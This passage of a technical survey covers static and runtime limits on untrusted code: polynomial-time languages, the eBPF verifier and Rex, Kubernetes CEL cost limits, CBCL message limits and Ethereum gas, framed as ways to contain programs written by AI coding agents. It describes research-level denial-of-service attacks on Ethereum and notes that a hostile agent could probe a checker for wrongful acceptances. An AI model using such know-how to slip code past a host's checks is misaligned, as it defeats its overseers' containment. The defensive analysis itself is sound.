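*On an interpretation of safe recursion in light affine logic* (Murawski and Ong, 2004) translates safe recursion into a close relative of Girard's logic. The translation covers only programs that never copy safe values, and such programs can't compute every polynomial-time function. A thesis by Schimanski shows that an extended version of the same logic can express LFPL programs. An author who can't write a program in one of these languages may therefore be able to write it in another.

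### Fast and correct

*Polynomial Time and Dependent Types* (Atkey, 2024) combines a guarantee of polynomial running time with proofs of correctness. The Djinnlang specifications in the previous section kept correctness separate from running time. Atkey builds two systems. In the first, a program can copy numbers from its input and use them to control loops, but it can't make new numbers. This is enough to compute every polynomial-time function, but programming in it is awkward. For instance, a program can't turn a list into a search tree and then go through the tree. The second system uses diamonds and allows such steps.

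Correctness proofs must mention the same data many times, which conflicts with a rule that a program may use each variable once. Atkey's systems give each variable a number of permitted uses and count a mention inside a type as zero. In his example, a program sorts a list by insertion, and a proof shows that the output is a sorted rearrangement of the input. The proof can refer to the list as often as needed because the proof doesn't run with the program.

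The time limit covers only the program. Atkey allows unrestricted recursion inside types, and the type checker has to carry it out, so the host also needs a time limit for the checker, as it does with proofs.

### Polynomial time can be 32 years

A program that takes *n*³ steps on *n* items needs 10¹⁸ steps for a million items. At 10⁹ steps a second, that takes about 32 years. A program with ten nested loops over a list of 100 items takes 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,200 years. Programs that run this long are easy to write in any of these languages.

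Atkey shows why such long calculations count as "feasible". The definition of polynomial time follows from three assumptions: going through the whole input is feasible, doing one feasible calculation after another is feasible, and doing a feasible calculation for every element of the input is feasible. Each use of the third assumption multiplies the running time by *n*, the size of the input, and a program can use it any number of times.

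The boundary also excludes some harmless programs. A program that tries every subset of 20 items needs about a million rounds, which takes a moment on any computer. But the number of rounds doubles with each added item, so a polynomial-time language has to exclude the general version of the program, even if the host only ever runs it on 20 items.

### Every function, but not every algorithm

The completeness theorems promise less to a programmer than they seem to. Hoffmann proves that LFPL can compute every polynomial-time function whose output is no longer than its input, and that it can compute the others too if the program may return its output in the hidden store instead of an ordinary list. (Hofmann's own proof from 2002 had errors. In one of them, the simulated memory had no room at all when the input was very short.)

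In his proof, Hoffmann takes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that finishes within P(*n*) steps, and writes an LFPL program that simulates it for P(*n*) steps. To reach one cell of the simulated memory, the program may have to go through whole lists. Like the other proofs, Hoffmann's doesn't translate an author's algorithm into the language.

The construction also requires the polynomial P in advance, so an agent whose program LFPL rejected could use it only if the agent already knew a bound on the program's running time. It would then be simpler to keep the original program and add a counter that stops it after P(*n*) steps.

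Better language design can admit more polynomial-time programs, but by Gajser's theorem, no language whose rules a host can check contains all of them and no others. How much the missing programs matter depends on the task. LFPL accepts insertion sort, list reversal and both ways of removing duplicates, but it rejects a program that builds a list of all pairs of records and then goes through it, because that list is longer than the input.

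### Some programs have to be enormous

Manuel Blum proved another limit in *On the Size of Machines* (1967). In any language whose programs all stop, some functions need vastly longer programs than they do in a general-purpose language. The following program D, written in a general-purpose language, shows why.

1. D obtains its own length, L characters.
2. Given a number *k*, D finds the *k*th program of the restricted language, listing shorter programs first. If that program has more than 2^L characters, D returns 0.
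3. Otherwise, D runs that program on *k*, adds 1 to the result and returns the sum.

D always stops, because every program in the restricted language does. Its output differs from that of every restricted program of up to 2^L characters on at least one input, so none of them computes the same function. A longer restricted program can, because D's output is nonzero for only finitely many inputs and the program can store those outputs in a table. If D has 1,000 characters, that program needs more than 10³⁰¹ characters. The same argument works with any computable function in place of 2^L.

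Programmers are unlikely to need D, which is designed only to produce different output from other programs, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary tasks need longer code. The missing algorithms are a more serious problem for an agent's daily work.

### From a guarantee to a budget

If a host accepts only programs in one of these languages, every program it runs will stop, regardless of who wrote it or why. The check is mechanical and doesn't require the agent to supply a loop invariant or a time annotation. But knowing that a program will finish eventually is of little use to a host that needs an answer within 30 seconds, and a timeout also stops every program, at a time the host chooses.

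To get a budget, the host must still calculate the program's polynomial and plug in the input size. The restricted language makes this easier, since its rules guarantee that a polynomial exists and the nesting of the recursions gives its degree. AARA often finds tighter bounds and accepts programs that make their data larger, but it can fail to find any bound. The restricted language would also require an agent to write in an unfamiliar style. Hoffmann mentions one practical descendant, in the functional language Koka, which uses LFPL's type system to ensure that certain programs reuse their memory.

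A polynomial bound therefore keeps a program's running time low only if the polynomial is small. With a limit of 10⁹ steps, a host could run a program with a bound of 5*n*² on up to 14,142 records, but one with a bound of *n*¹⁰ on only seven.

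## Where are static limits used on untrusted code today?

The Linux kernel and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, both check small programs before running them and reject any that could exceed a fixed number of steps. A fixed limit avoids the weakness of polynomial-time languages, which accept a program even if its bound is *n*¹⁰ steps for an input of size *n*. CBCL, a 2026 research language, sets similar limits on the messages AI agents send each other.

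### A million simulated instructions

eBPF lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine. Before the kernel loads an eBPF program, a component called the verifier therefore checks that the program stops, uses only memory it may use and releases every lock it takes.

The verifier simulates the program without real data. For each register (a slot that holds one value), it tracks what kind of value could be there, such as a number or a pointer to some area of memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a program that stores 1 in register R6, calls a function, copies R6 to the output and exits. The verifier accepts this program but would reject it if it used R1 instead of R6, because R1 is no longer readable after a function call.

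When a program reaches a test, the eBPF verifier simulates both branches. According to eBPF Docs, it counts the instructions on all branches together and rejects the program if the total exceeds one million. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives this as the current limit, and *bpf: better error reporting when verifier hits 1M instructions limit*, a set of kernel changes proposed in May 2026, uses the same figure. Programs from users without special permissions must also contain no more than 4,096 instructions.

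Most programs never reach the limit, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023). In an example from *test verifier changes on cilium bpf programs* (2025), the verifier checked a program from the networking project Cilium by simulating 748 instructions, which took 306 microseconds. But a program with many branches can reach the limit quickly. Twenty independent tests in a row create 2²⁰ (about a million) paths in a program that might have only 60 instructions. The verifier keeps the number of paths down by abandoning a path when it reaches a state that an earlier path already covered.

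Loops use up the allowance too. LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, a 2026 report from a Linux news site, explains that the verifier simulates a simple loop round by round until it ends. A loop of ten instructions that runs 200,000 times therefore exceeds the limit, although a modern processor would finish it in a few milliseconds. If the customer-records program ran as eBPF and needed ten instructions for each comparison, the verifier could accept it for at most 447 records, even without counting branches. The programmer would have to write the maximum into the program, because the verifier has no access to the file.

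### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

Any checker that never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones, and eBPF developers have had to work around many such rejections. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) collects 72 changes that developers made to popular eBPF projects because of problems with the verifier, and confirms that the original program was safe in every case.

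The most common remedy, used in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that had exceeded the verifier's limits. BMC, for example, speeds up a database cache by answering some requests inside the kernel. It needed two programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing traffic, but its developers had to split them into seven and restrict the size of the data that BMC could handle. The verifier's limits have risen since then.

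The eBPF verifier also rejects programs for reasons unrelated to size. In one Cilium program, a field declared as a 32-bit number held a pointer. The compiler copied it correctly, but the verifier then classified it as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it as an address. The developers had to add low-level instructions by hand to prevent that copy. Many eBPF programs pass the verifier only at one particular compiler setting.

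The researchers found these changes by searching for them, so the 72 cases show what goes wrong but not how often. They do show that when the verifier refuses a program, fixing it can take skilled work. The verifier's error messages refer to the compiled instructions, and developers often can't trace them back to a line of their own code.

### Accepted programs that run too long

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), examined the opposite error. Jia, Sahu and colleagues wrote a program that passed the verifier, ran it for 800 seconds, and calculated that a more elaborate version could run for millions of years.

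The program got past the limit by using helper functions, which are ordinary kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. The verifier checks how a program calls a helper but does not simulate what the helper does, so a program with a low instruction count can still cause a huge amount of work. In terms of the five tests, the cost model leaves out the helpers' work, which can take a lot of time.

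Helpers also add to the code that must be trusted. Linux 5.18 had 249 of them, and about a third could call on 500 or more other kernel functions. In the kernel's change history for 2021 and 2022, the researchers found 40 security-related bugs in this part of the system, 18 in helpers and 22 in the verifier. Some of the verifier bugs let an accepted program read or change kernel memory it should not have been able to reach. Even with a perfect verifier, the kernel would still depend on the compiler that turns eBPF instructions into machine code, which has also had serious bugs.

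These failures matter less for eBPF than they would for a sandbox, because the people who load eBPF programs are usually trusted. The Rex paper (Jia et al.) reports that the kernel and the major Linux distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users load them. One reason is that the verifier can't fully prevent attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. The verifier's remaining aim is to stop programming errors from crashing or freezing the machine. An agent that can load eBPF programs therefore usually has administrator rights already, and could do plenty of damage without eBPF.

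### A safe language and a timer

The same group's alternative, Rex, removes the verifier. Developers write kernel programs in Rust, whose type system rules out most memory errors, and Rex forbids the "unsafe" features that switch the checks off. A program that compiles should be safe to load, so developers need to learn only one set of rules. The researchers rewrote BMC with Rex and report simpler code with no loss of speed.

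Rust's types do not guarantee that a program stops, so Rex adds a timer. The timer goes off periodically on each processor and checks how long the program has been running. If the program has run too long, the timer makes it jump to a routine that releases its locks and other kernel resources and then exits. Rex keeps a list of those resources while the program runs, because killing the program without releasing them could leave a lock held forever.

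Rex bounds stack memory statically when it can. If a program has no recursion and no calls with unknown targets, the compiler adds up the stack memory its functions need. Otherwise, the compiler inserts a check before each call, and the check ends the program if its stack use exceeds four pages (16 kilobytes on common processors).

Rex's timer can't interrupt a program while a helper function is running, since that could leave the kernel's records in a bad state, so Rex waits for the helper to return. The timer also can't stop programs that run inside the most urgent kind of hardware interrupt. Rex also adds the Rust compiler to the trusted base, and the compiler is much larger than the eBPF verifier. The 2023 paper proposed that a trusted compiler sign each program and that the kernel check only the signature. If an agent wrote the program, the host would have to run that compiler itself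 and keep the signing key away from the agent.

The kernel's developers have kept the verifier and tried to improve it. Alexei Starovoitov raised the limit to a million instructions in *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, arguing that whether a program loaded would now depend only on how capable the verifier was, and that the verifier would improve with every release. LWN's report describes work in 2026 on better handling of loops. Others are trying to prove parts of the verifier correct, according to LWN's *Leading items* (2025).

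In November 2025, Hao Sun's *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* proposed a version of Necula's proof-carrying code. The kernel would keep its simple simulation, and software outside the kernel would supply a proof when the simulation was too imprecise to accept a program. The kernel would then refuse fewer safe programs without having to do much more complicated reasoning itself. The proposal would not bound the work that helpers do.

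### Kubernetes: declare the size of the list

Kubernetes stores a description of everything that should be running on a group of machines. Users can define new kinds of records and attach validation rules, such as "the minimum number of copies may not exceed the maximum". They write the rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and Kubernetes runs them inside its central server, where a slow rule could delay everyone else.

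A CEL program is a single expression. It can go through a list, but it can't loop forever or call itself, so it always finishes, like programs in the previous section's languages. Kubernetes still needs a measure of how long it will take. The Kubernetes documentation describes a cost model that depends only on the expression and its data, so the count is the same on every machine. A simple comparison counts as 1 unit, and writing out a list counts as at least 40. Searching a text for a pattern counts as the length of the pattern times the length of the text.

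Kubernetes uses this cost model twice. When somebody submits a rule, the server estimates how many units it could use at most, and rejects it if the estimate exceeds 10 million or if the estimates for all the rules in one definition total more than 100 million. When the rule runs, the server counts the units it actually uses. According to Kubernetes' *config.go* (2023), the server stops an expression at 1 million units, which takes roughly a tenth of a second, and stops the validation of a whole record at 10 million.

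The estimate depends on the size of lists that don't exist yet. Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-2876* (2021), sets a maximum size based on the server's 3 MB request limit. A number in a list takes up at least two bytes, including the comma, so the longest possible list has about 1.57 million numbers. In tests, a rule that went through such a list once took about 0.4 seconds, so rules of that kind can usually pass without a declared size, but a rule that compares every pair of numbers can't.

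Suppose each record contains a list of customer numbers, and a rule requires them all to be different. For each number, the rule goes through the whole list and checks that exactly one entry matches. A list of *n* numbers needs *n*² comparisons.

| Declared maximum length | Estimated comparisons | When the rule is submitted | When it runs on a full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2.5 × 10¹² | Refused | – |
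| 5,000 | 25,000,000 | Refused | – |
| 3,000 | 9,000,000 | Accepted | Stopped at 1,000,000 |
| 900 | 810,000 | Accepted | Finishes |
| 16 | 256 | Accepted | Finishes |

These figures include only comparisons. Kubernetes also counts other operations toward the limit, so the real thresholds are lower. The last row resembles a real networking schema, *gateway v1*, which uses pairwise rules to prevent duplicate addresses and limits the list to 16 entries.

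Declaring a maximum is easy, and an author gains nothing by declaring a false one, because Kubernetes also enforces the maximum. The server would reject a list of 17 addresses, for example. This avoids the problem with the invoice program, whose author could choose a misleading measure of size.

The estimate can be far too high. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a rule requires every string in a list to contain a certain phrase. If no maximum sizes are declared, the estimate is more than 100 times over the limit. It multiplies the largest possible number of strings, about a million very short ones, by the length of the longest possible string, about three million characters. The result is about 3 × 10¹² characters, although no request can hold more than about three million. The server accepts the rule if the list may hold at most 25 strings of at most 10 characters each, or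 250 characters in all.

Flaws in the estimator have also blocked useful rules. Developers of the same networking schema wrote a rule against duplicate header names, ignoring capitalization, but Kubernetes could not accept it because of a problem with the estimator, so they had to keep a separate program just for that check. Red Hat describes another bug, since fixed, in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of certain fields. Both errors made the server refuse too much, which is safer than accepting too much.

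### Why keep both limits?

The limit on estimates is ten times higher than the limit on a single run, so a rule can pass the check and still fail later, like the one with a maximum of 3,000. The static limit therefore can't by itself protect the server from a slow rule. Its main purpose, according to the design document, is to give authors useful feedback. If Kubernetes had only the runtime limit, a rule could work for months and then suddenly block an unusually long list. The static check catches most such rules while the author is still working on them, and the error message suggests declaring a maximum.

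The runtime limit can then be strict without causing much trouble. Google Open Source Blog's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) reports that rules rarely reach it, except when a large record consists almost entirely of one long list. Kubernetes also stops a rule if the request that triggered it is cancelled.

### Messages that can't run away

CBCL (Common Business Communication Language) applies static limits to the messages that software agents send each other, such as "tell", "ask" and "reply", rather than to whole programs (O'Connor, 2026). It has eight basic message types. An agent can define new types, collect them in a "dialect" and send it to other agents, which check it before installing it.

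Each new type is a template that expands into a message built from the basic types. A logistics dialect might define "track-shipment", which takes a parcel number and expands into a "tell" message to a tracking service. A template can insert the values it receives and choose between fixed alternatives, but it can't loop, and CBCL never expands the result a second time.

Three rules apply to every dialect.

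1. No template may refer to itself, either directly or through other templates.
2. A dialect must declare its limits, which may not exceed a nesting depth of 64, an expanded size of 8,192 characters and a checking time of one second.
3. No dialect may redefine the eight basic types.

The ban on self-reference stops a template called "bomb" that expands into two more bombs. The size limit is still needed because templates can produce long output without recursion. A template that repeats its input 100 times would turn 100 characters into 10,000, but CBCL stops the expansion at the declared limit. One second is far more time than the check needs, since looking for self-references in a full dialect took 1.83 microseconds on a laptop-class processor.

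O'Connor used the proof assistant Lean to prove 176 theorems about a model of CBCL. They show that the parser, which reads messages, always finishes and accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. They also show that the check for self-reference misses no cycles, that expansion always ends, and that an approved dialect can't redefine a basic type. Another 50 of the theorems build up to a proof that installing dialects never makes the language harder to parse. It remains a deterministic context-free language, so a simple machine can read its messages from left to right, and each message has only one possible structure.

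The proofs cover the Lean model and a parser generated from it. The version intended for real use is about 11,000 lines of Rust, which O'Connor tested against the generated parser but did not prove correct. The model also leaves out the one-second limit, because it counts steps and the clock was added in the Rust version. Like Kubernetes, the Rust version counts again during each expansion, tracking depth, size and time.

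CBCL also does not limit what happens after a message arrives. A 60-character message telling another agent to post every customer's records would pass all three rules. The limits don't stop an agent from sending a million small messages or an endless series of new dialects either, so O'Connor leaves rate limits to each deployment.

The language is too weak for most calculations. A template can't add up the items on an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, so agents have to do this work in ordinary code outside CBCL. So far, O'Connor has tested five example dialects covering 37 message types.

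### Short programs, declared inputs and cheap refusals

Static limits work well in Kubernetes because the rules are short, their authors can declare how large the input may be, and a refusal does little harm. Refusing a rule breaks nothing because the rule is not yet in use, and adding a maximum length often gets it accepted. CBCL templates are even shorter, and an agent whose dialect is refused can fall back on the basic messages.

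eBPF began with similar advantages, when people used it for simple packet filters. As they wrote larger programs, refusals became more expensive, and developers looked for ways round them. One way was to move work into helper functions, which the verifier does not examine. Jia and colleagues found in 2023 that the kernel was gaining about 50 helpers every two years. Strict limits can therefore weaken a guarantee indirectly, by pushing work into places where nobody checks it. eBPF also had no runtime limit that would have stopped the 800-second program, whereas Kubernetes and CBCL both count as they run.

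Most scripts that coding agents write resemble large eBPF programs more than validation rules. They call libraries whose resource use is unknown, and their input often has no declared size. Part of the customer-records program could be written in CEL, since a CEL rule can find duplicates in a list of known maximum length. But CEL expressions have no side effects, so the program would still need some other way to post its summary.

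A rejected program is less of a problem when an agent wrote it, because the agent can rewrite it in seconds where a developer might need a day. That speed helps with honest mistakes, but it also lets a hostile agent make many more attempts to find a program that the checker wrongly accepts. Neither eBPF nor Kubernetes has been exposed much to that kind of author. Defining new kinds of records in Kubernetes is a privileged operation, and Linux now usually reserves eBPF for trusted users.

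## How does gas stop a runaway smart contract?

Gas stops a runaway smart contract by charging for every operation and halting the program once it has used up the gas its sender allowed. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers, called nodes, keep in sync. Ethereum runs programs from anyone, including people who want to damage it, whereas Linux and Kubernetes mostly check code from trusted users.

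Every node that verifies the record reruns every contract, so an endless loop would freeze the whole network. Gas limits a contract by counting operations instead of seconds, which makes every node stop at the same instruction. A timeout could leave nodes with different results, because a fast node might finish a program that a slow node had cut off.

### One transaction, step by step

To run a contract, somebody sends the network a transaction.

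1. The sender names the contract, supplies its input, and sets a gas limit and a price per unit of gas. The sender's account must hold enough money to pay for the whole limit.
2. The node charges a base amount, usually 21,000 gas.
3. Before each instruction, the node subtracts that instruction's price from the remaining gas.
4. If the program finishes, its changes become part of the record. The sender pays for the gas used and keeps the rest.
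5. If the next instruction costs more than the remaining gas, the node stops the program and undoes all its changes to stored data and balances. The sender still pays for the whole limit.

*Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) works through a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer. At the time, its three instructions for loading numbers cost 3 gas each, the multiplication cost 5 and the storage cost 20,000. With the base charge, the total was 41,014. If the sender had set a limit of 41,000, the node would have done the multiplication but stopped before storing the answer, because only 19,986 gas remained. The sender would still have paid for all 41,000 gas, about 5 cents at the median price measured in the paper.

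The sender pays for a failed run because the nodes have already done the work, and this makes attacks expensive. *GASOL* (2019), which presents a tool for analysing contracts, explains that gas exists partly to deter senders from wasting other people's computing power.

Since an upgrade in December 2025, no transaction may have a gas limit above 16,777,216 (2²⁴). Nodes reject any transaction with a higher limit without running it. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) explain in *EIP-7825*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposal for the cap, that a single transaction could previously use up a whole block, the batch of transactions that nodes add to the record together. *Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the cap would mainly affect a small number of sophisticated users.

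Each block also has a gas limit. yyctrader's *Glamsterdam Upgrade Set To Triple Ethereum's Execution Capacity* puts it at 60 million gas in 2026, enough for three transactions of the maximum size. This limit caps the network's total work, however many people send transactions.

### Paying for memory

A contract's temporary memory consists of 32-byte words, and their price rises faster than their number. Using *a* words costs

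3*a* + *a*²/512 gas,

rounded down. For 1,024 words, or 32 kilobytes, this comes to 3,072 + 2,048 = 5,120 gas. Ten times as many words cost 30,720 + 204,800 = 235,520 gas, which is 46 times as much.

The node charges for all memory up to the highest address the program touches, even if the program skips most of it. A program that tries to read address 2¹⁰⁰ therefore runs out of gas at once. The program can't return memory for a refund, so the charge depends on peak use. Under the cap of 2²⁴ gas, one call can use at most about 2.9 megabytes.

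However, when one contract calls another, the second contract gets its own memory, and its gas charge is calculated separately. Ten nested calls that use 1,024 words each require 51,200 gas for memory, plus the gas for the calls themselves, while a single call using all 10,240 words would require 235,520 for memory. One recent proposal would have made the memory charge linear, and another would have set a clear limit on total memory across calls. Ethereum's developers declined both for the next upgrade.

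### Comparing records under a gas limit

A contract can't open a file or contact an outside service, so suppose its storage already holds the customer records, one per slot. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the current charges as 2,100 gas for a transaction's first read of a slot and 100 gas for each later read of that slot.

The program reads one record at the start of each of its *n* rounds and another for each comparison. The first read of each record costs 2,100 gas and the other *n*(*n* − 1)/2 reads cost 100. With the base charge, the total is

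21,000 + 2,100*n* + 50*n*(*n* − 1).

| Records | Gas needed | With a limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46,500 | Finishes |
| 100 | 726,000 | Finishes |
| 120 | 987,000 | Finishes |
| 121 | 1,001,100 | Stops, and the node undoes its changes |
| 1,000 | 52,071,000 | Stops, and the node undoes its changes |

If the program deletes duplicates as it finds them, the failed run with 121 records undoes every deletion. Raising the limit helps only up to 558 records, the most that fit under the cap of 2²⁴. The formula leaves out the arithmetic inside the loop, so the real maximum is lower.

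### The attacks of 2016

Gas is a sound meter in that no transaction can use more than its limit. Its main failures have come from how much gas is charged for each operation. If the charge for an operation is too low, a sender can make the network do a lot of work for very little gas.

In September 2016 an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that executed the EXTCODESIZE instruction many times. This instruction looks up the length of another contract's code. It then cost 20 gas, so about 1,500 lookups cost less than a cent. Each lookup forced the node to search its disk. When Perez and Livshits replayed these transactions, each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. During the attack the network produced blocks at less than half its normal rate.

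A second attack used SUICIDE, an instruction that deletes a contract and sends its money to a chosen address. It was free, to encourage people to delete contracts they no longer needed. If the address didn't exist, Ethereum created an account for it, also for free. The attacker used this to fill the nodes' memory with new accounts.

The Ethereum Foundation (2016), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, advised miners, who assembled the blocks at the time, to temporarily cut the block limit to 500,000 gas. Developers then raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 gas and that of SUICIDE from 0 to 5,000, with an extra charge for creating an account. A later upgrade removed the empty accounts. *EIP-160* (Buterin, 2016) also raised the price of exponentiation, because benchmarks suggested that it was 4 to 8 times too low.

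A gas price that was correct when set can also become too low, because reading from Ethereum's record takes more work as the record grows. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) explains that finding one account took eight or nine database lookups, each of which could need several disk operations. ChainSecurity, a company that audits smart contracts, describes a change that raised the price of a storage read from 200 to 800 gas. The first read in a transaction now costs 2,100 gas, more than ten times the 200-gas price.

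### Breeding slow contracts

The 2016 attackers found two underpriced instructions. Perez and Livshits searched systematically for whole programs that take a long time to run relative to the gas they use. They began by replaying two and a half months of transactions and timing individual instructions.

| Instruction | Gas | Average time in nanoseconds | Gas per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 82 | 36.5 |
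| Multiplication | 5 | 97 | 51.6 |
| Division | 5 | 476 | 10.5 |
| Exponentiation | about 51 | 288 | 177.1 |

For the same amount of gas, division ran about 17 times as long as exponentiation. Setting a gas amount for instructions that read stored data was even harder. Test contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the operating system already had the data they needed in memory, but they used the same amount of gas, so no fixed amount can match the running time in both cases.

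In another sample, the gas a transaction used correlated strongly with the new storage it took up (0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and less with its running time (0.51). Perez and Livshits call the second correlation very weak, which is an overstatement, but it still allowed for many programs that used little gas and ran slowly.

They looked for such programs with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

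1. Generate random programs of about 4,000 instructions, choosing slow instructions more often than fast ones.
2. Run each program and divide the gas it used by the seconds it took.
3. Build new programs from parts of existing ones, replace some instructions at random, and favour the programs with the lowest gas per second.
4. Repeat with the new programs.

The researchers ran each program only once during the search, because a second run would have found its data already in memory. They left out loops for the same reason, so every program was a straight list of instructions that a checker could easily prove would finish.

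On Perez and Livshits's machine, an average transaction used about 20 million gas per second of running time. Their first generation of programs used 1.25 million gas per second, and the figure levelled off near 110,000 after about 200 generations. In the worst case, contracts using 9.9 million gas, roughly a full block at the time, took 93 seconds to run, which is over 180 times slower than an average transaction. Perez and Livshits describe their contracts as on average more than 100 times slower than typical ones.

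They then tried 10 million gas of the slow contracts on the main programs that people use to run a node.

| Node software | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Aleth | 93.6 |
| Geth | 75.6 |
| Parity | 47.1 |
| Parity on a faster server | 18.2 |
| Geth after a fix | 3.3 |

A new block arrived about every 13 seconds, so all the unfixed versions would have fallen behind. At late-2019 prices, an attacker could have kept ordinary machines from catching up for about 74 cents per block. Nobody knew how many nodes ran on machines that slow, so the effect on the real network is uncertain. Ethereum's developers still took the report seriously and replied within a day.

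Geth's developers fixed the problem by making stored data faster to find. Higher gas prices had not been enough, because the slow contracts relied mainly on instructions that Ethereum had already made more expensive. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) had instead proposed charging extra when a contract executes one instruction far more often than normal contracts do. Perez and Livshits doubt that this would stop an attacker who knew about the rule. Such an attacker could start from Perez and Livshits's own programs, which mixed many instructions.

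### New prices for a bigger network

Underpriced operations do more damage as the block gas limit rises, because an attacker can fit more slow work into each block. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) reports that Ethereum's limit doubled during 2025. *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that developers have agreed on a limit of at least 200 million gas after Glamsterdam, the next major upgrade.

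Glamsterdam would therefore change many prices first. Silva and Dietrichs list the planned figures, which are not yet final.

| Operation | Current gas | Planned gas |
|---|---|---|
| First read of a storage slot in a transaction | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| First access to another account | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Surcharge for the first write to a storage slot | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| Creating a storage slot | 20,000 | 97,920, counted separately |
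| Calling an address that has no account yet | 25,000 | 183,600, counted separately |

The last two figures come from a flat rate of 1,530 gas for each byte that nodes must keep. A storage slot counts as 64 bytes, and 64 × 1,530 = 97,920.

The developers also planned to raise the gas price of some calculations, but dropped the plan because improvements in how nodes run transactions in parallel had made every calculation they examined fast enough. The target is for nodes to process at least 100 million gas per second whatever a contract does, so an instruction can be overpriced but not underpriced. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) similarly argues that developers should treat gas prices as measurements to keep updating rather than as constants.

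Even when each operation is charged accurately, adding all resource use into one gas total makes the limit lower than necessary for mixed workloads, because the limit has to be safe when every transaction in a block strains the same resource. Heimbach and Babel found that storage writes took 34.9% of execution gas on Ethereum in 2025, while on Base, a related network, storage reads and computation together took more than half. Glamsterdam partly addresses the problem by counting new stored data separately from execution. The cap of 2²⁴ gas would apply only to execution. Developers declined a broader proposal to count each resource separately.

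Changing the amount of gas an operation uses can break programs that worked before. One common way of sending money gives the recipient's code exactly 2,300 gas. That is enough for 11 storage reads at 200 gas each, two at 800, or one at 2,100.

Ethereum's researchers looked for such cases by replaying past transactions under the planned prices. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports that the large majority of contracts were unaffected and that most of the others needed only a higher gas limit. Some failed even with a much higher limit, typically because their code contained fixed gas amounts. ChainSecurity then found projects that the new prices would make vulnerable to attack. Developers have put the upgrade on hold until they resolve these problems, according to a November 6 post on the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development*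 blog.

### When the limit does the harm

A gas limit can also make a legitimate contract useless. Suppose the customer-records contract must finish searching for duplicates before it pays any refunds, and anyone may add a record. Once there are 559 records, the search needs 16,791,000 gas, more than any transaction may use. From then on, every attempt to pay a refund fails. Authors usually can't change a contract once it is on the blockchain, so the money inside may be permanently stuck.

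Growth alone can cause this, but an attacker can also do it deliberately. At current prices, creating 559 storage slots costs about 11.2 million gas, paid once. Glamsterdam would raise that to 54.7 million while leaving the price of reading the slots unchanged, making the attack about five times as expensive. Dedaub's *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security* warned that two earlier price changes would together make this kind of attack cheaper. One of them raised the price of a storage read from 200 to 800 gas, so a much shorter list was enough to exhaust the limit.

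A caller can do similar harm by giving a contract too little gas. When one contract calls another, it can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so that it has gas left to finish if the call fails. If the inner call runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes only the changes made inside that call.

Suppose a contract marks a refund as paid, calls a second contract to send the money, and doesn't check whether the call worked. An attacker sends a transaction that reaches the call with 320,000 gas left. The second contract gets at most 315,000. If it needs 400,000, it fails and no money moves. The first contract still has 5,000 gas, enough to finish, so the refund stays marked as paid.

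The first contract should check whether the call succeeded and cancel everything if it didn't. It could instead check beforehand that enough gas remains, but a change in how much gas an operation uses can make that check wrong. Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021) adds that the 63/64 rule makes it harder to estimate how much gas a transaction needs. In the example, the sender has to supply enough gas that about 406,350 remains when the first contract makes the call, so that the second contract receives 400,000.

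### Bounding the gas in advance

Wallets often estimate gas by simulating the transaction, and compilers offer estimates too, but neither method guarantees a safe limit. *V-Gas* (2019) used the Solidity compiler's estimates as limits, and 44.02% of transactions ran out of gas. The paper's own tool searches for inputs that make a contract use as much gas as possible. It found 25 previously unknown weaknesses in widely used contracts, but it can miss the input that uses the most gas.

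Static gas analysis calculates an upper bound on a contract's gas use from its code. *Running on Fumes* (2018) describes Gastap, a tool that turns a contract's bytecode into equations for the gas each part uses and passes them to a solver. The result can be a formula, like the one for the customer records. If the gas limit is above the bound, the contract can't run out of gas. TiML's typed bytecode gives the same assurance, but the programmer must write annotations.

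Gastap calculates the gas for instructions and for memory separately. To bound the instruction gas of a loop, its solver must find a limit on the number of iterations. The memory analysis doesn't need that limit if the loop uses no new memory, so it fails less often. The researchers ran the tool on 29,061 contracts with 258,541 functions, and Perez and Livshits report that it found bounds for almost all the real contracts in its tests.

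Ordinary code may be harder to bound than smart contracts. Contract authors have a strong reason to avoid long loops, because they pay for every round, and the price of every instruction is public. Neither is true of the scripts that coding agents write.

The author can also use a formula to see what to change. The bound for the customer-records contract grows with the square of the list's length, so the author could make the contract refuse new records after the 500th, or spread the search over several transactions, each saving its place for the next. MadMax, a tool that Perez and Livshits describe, looks directly for loops over lists that can grow without limit. It does not calculate how much gas they use, so it is fast enough to check every contract on Ethereum in 10 hours.

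All these bounds depend on how much gas each operation currently uses. A contract that adds ten records creates ten storage slots, which uses 200,000 gas today and would use 979,200 under the Glamsterdam plan. A gas bound therefore needs recalculating whenever these amounts change, even if the contract stays the same.

### Metering an agent's program the same way

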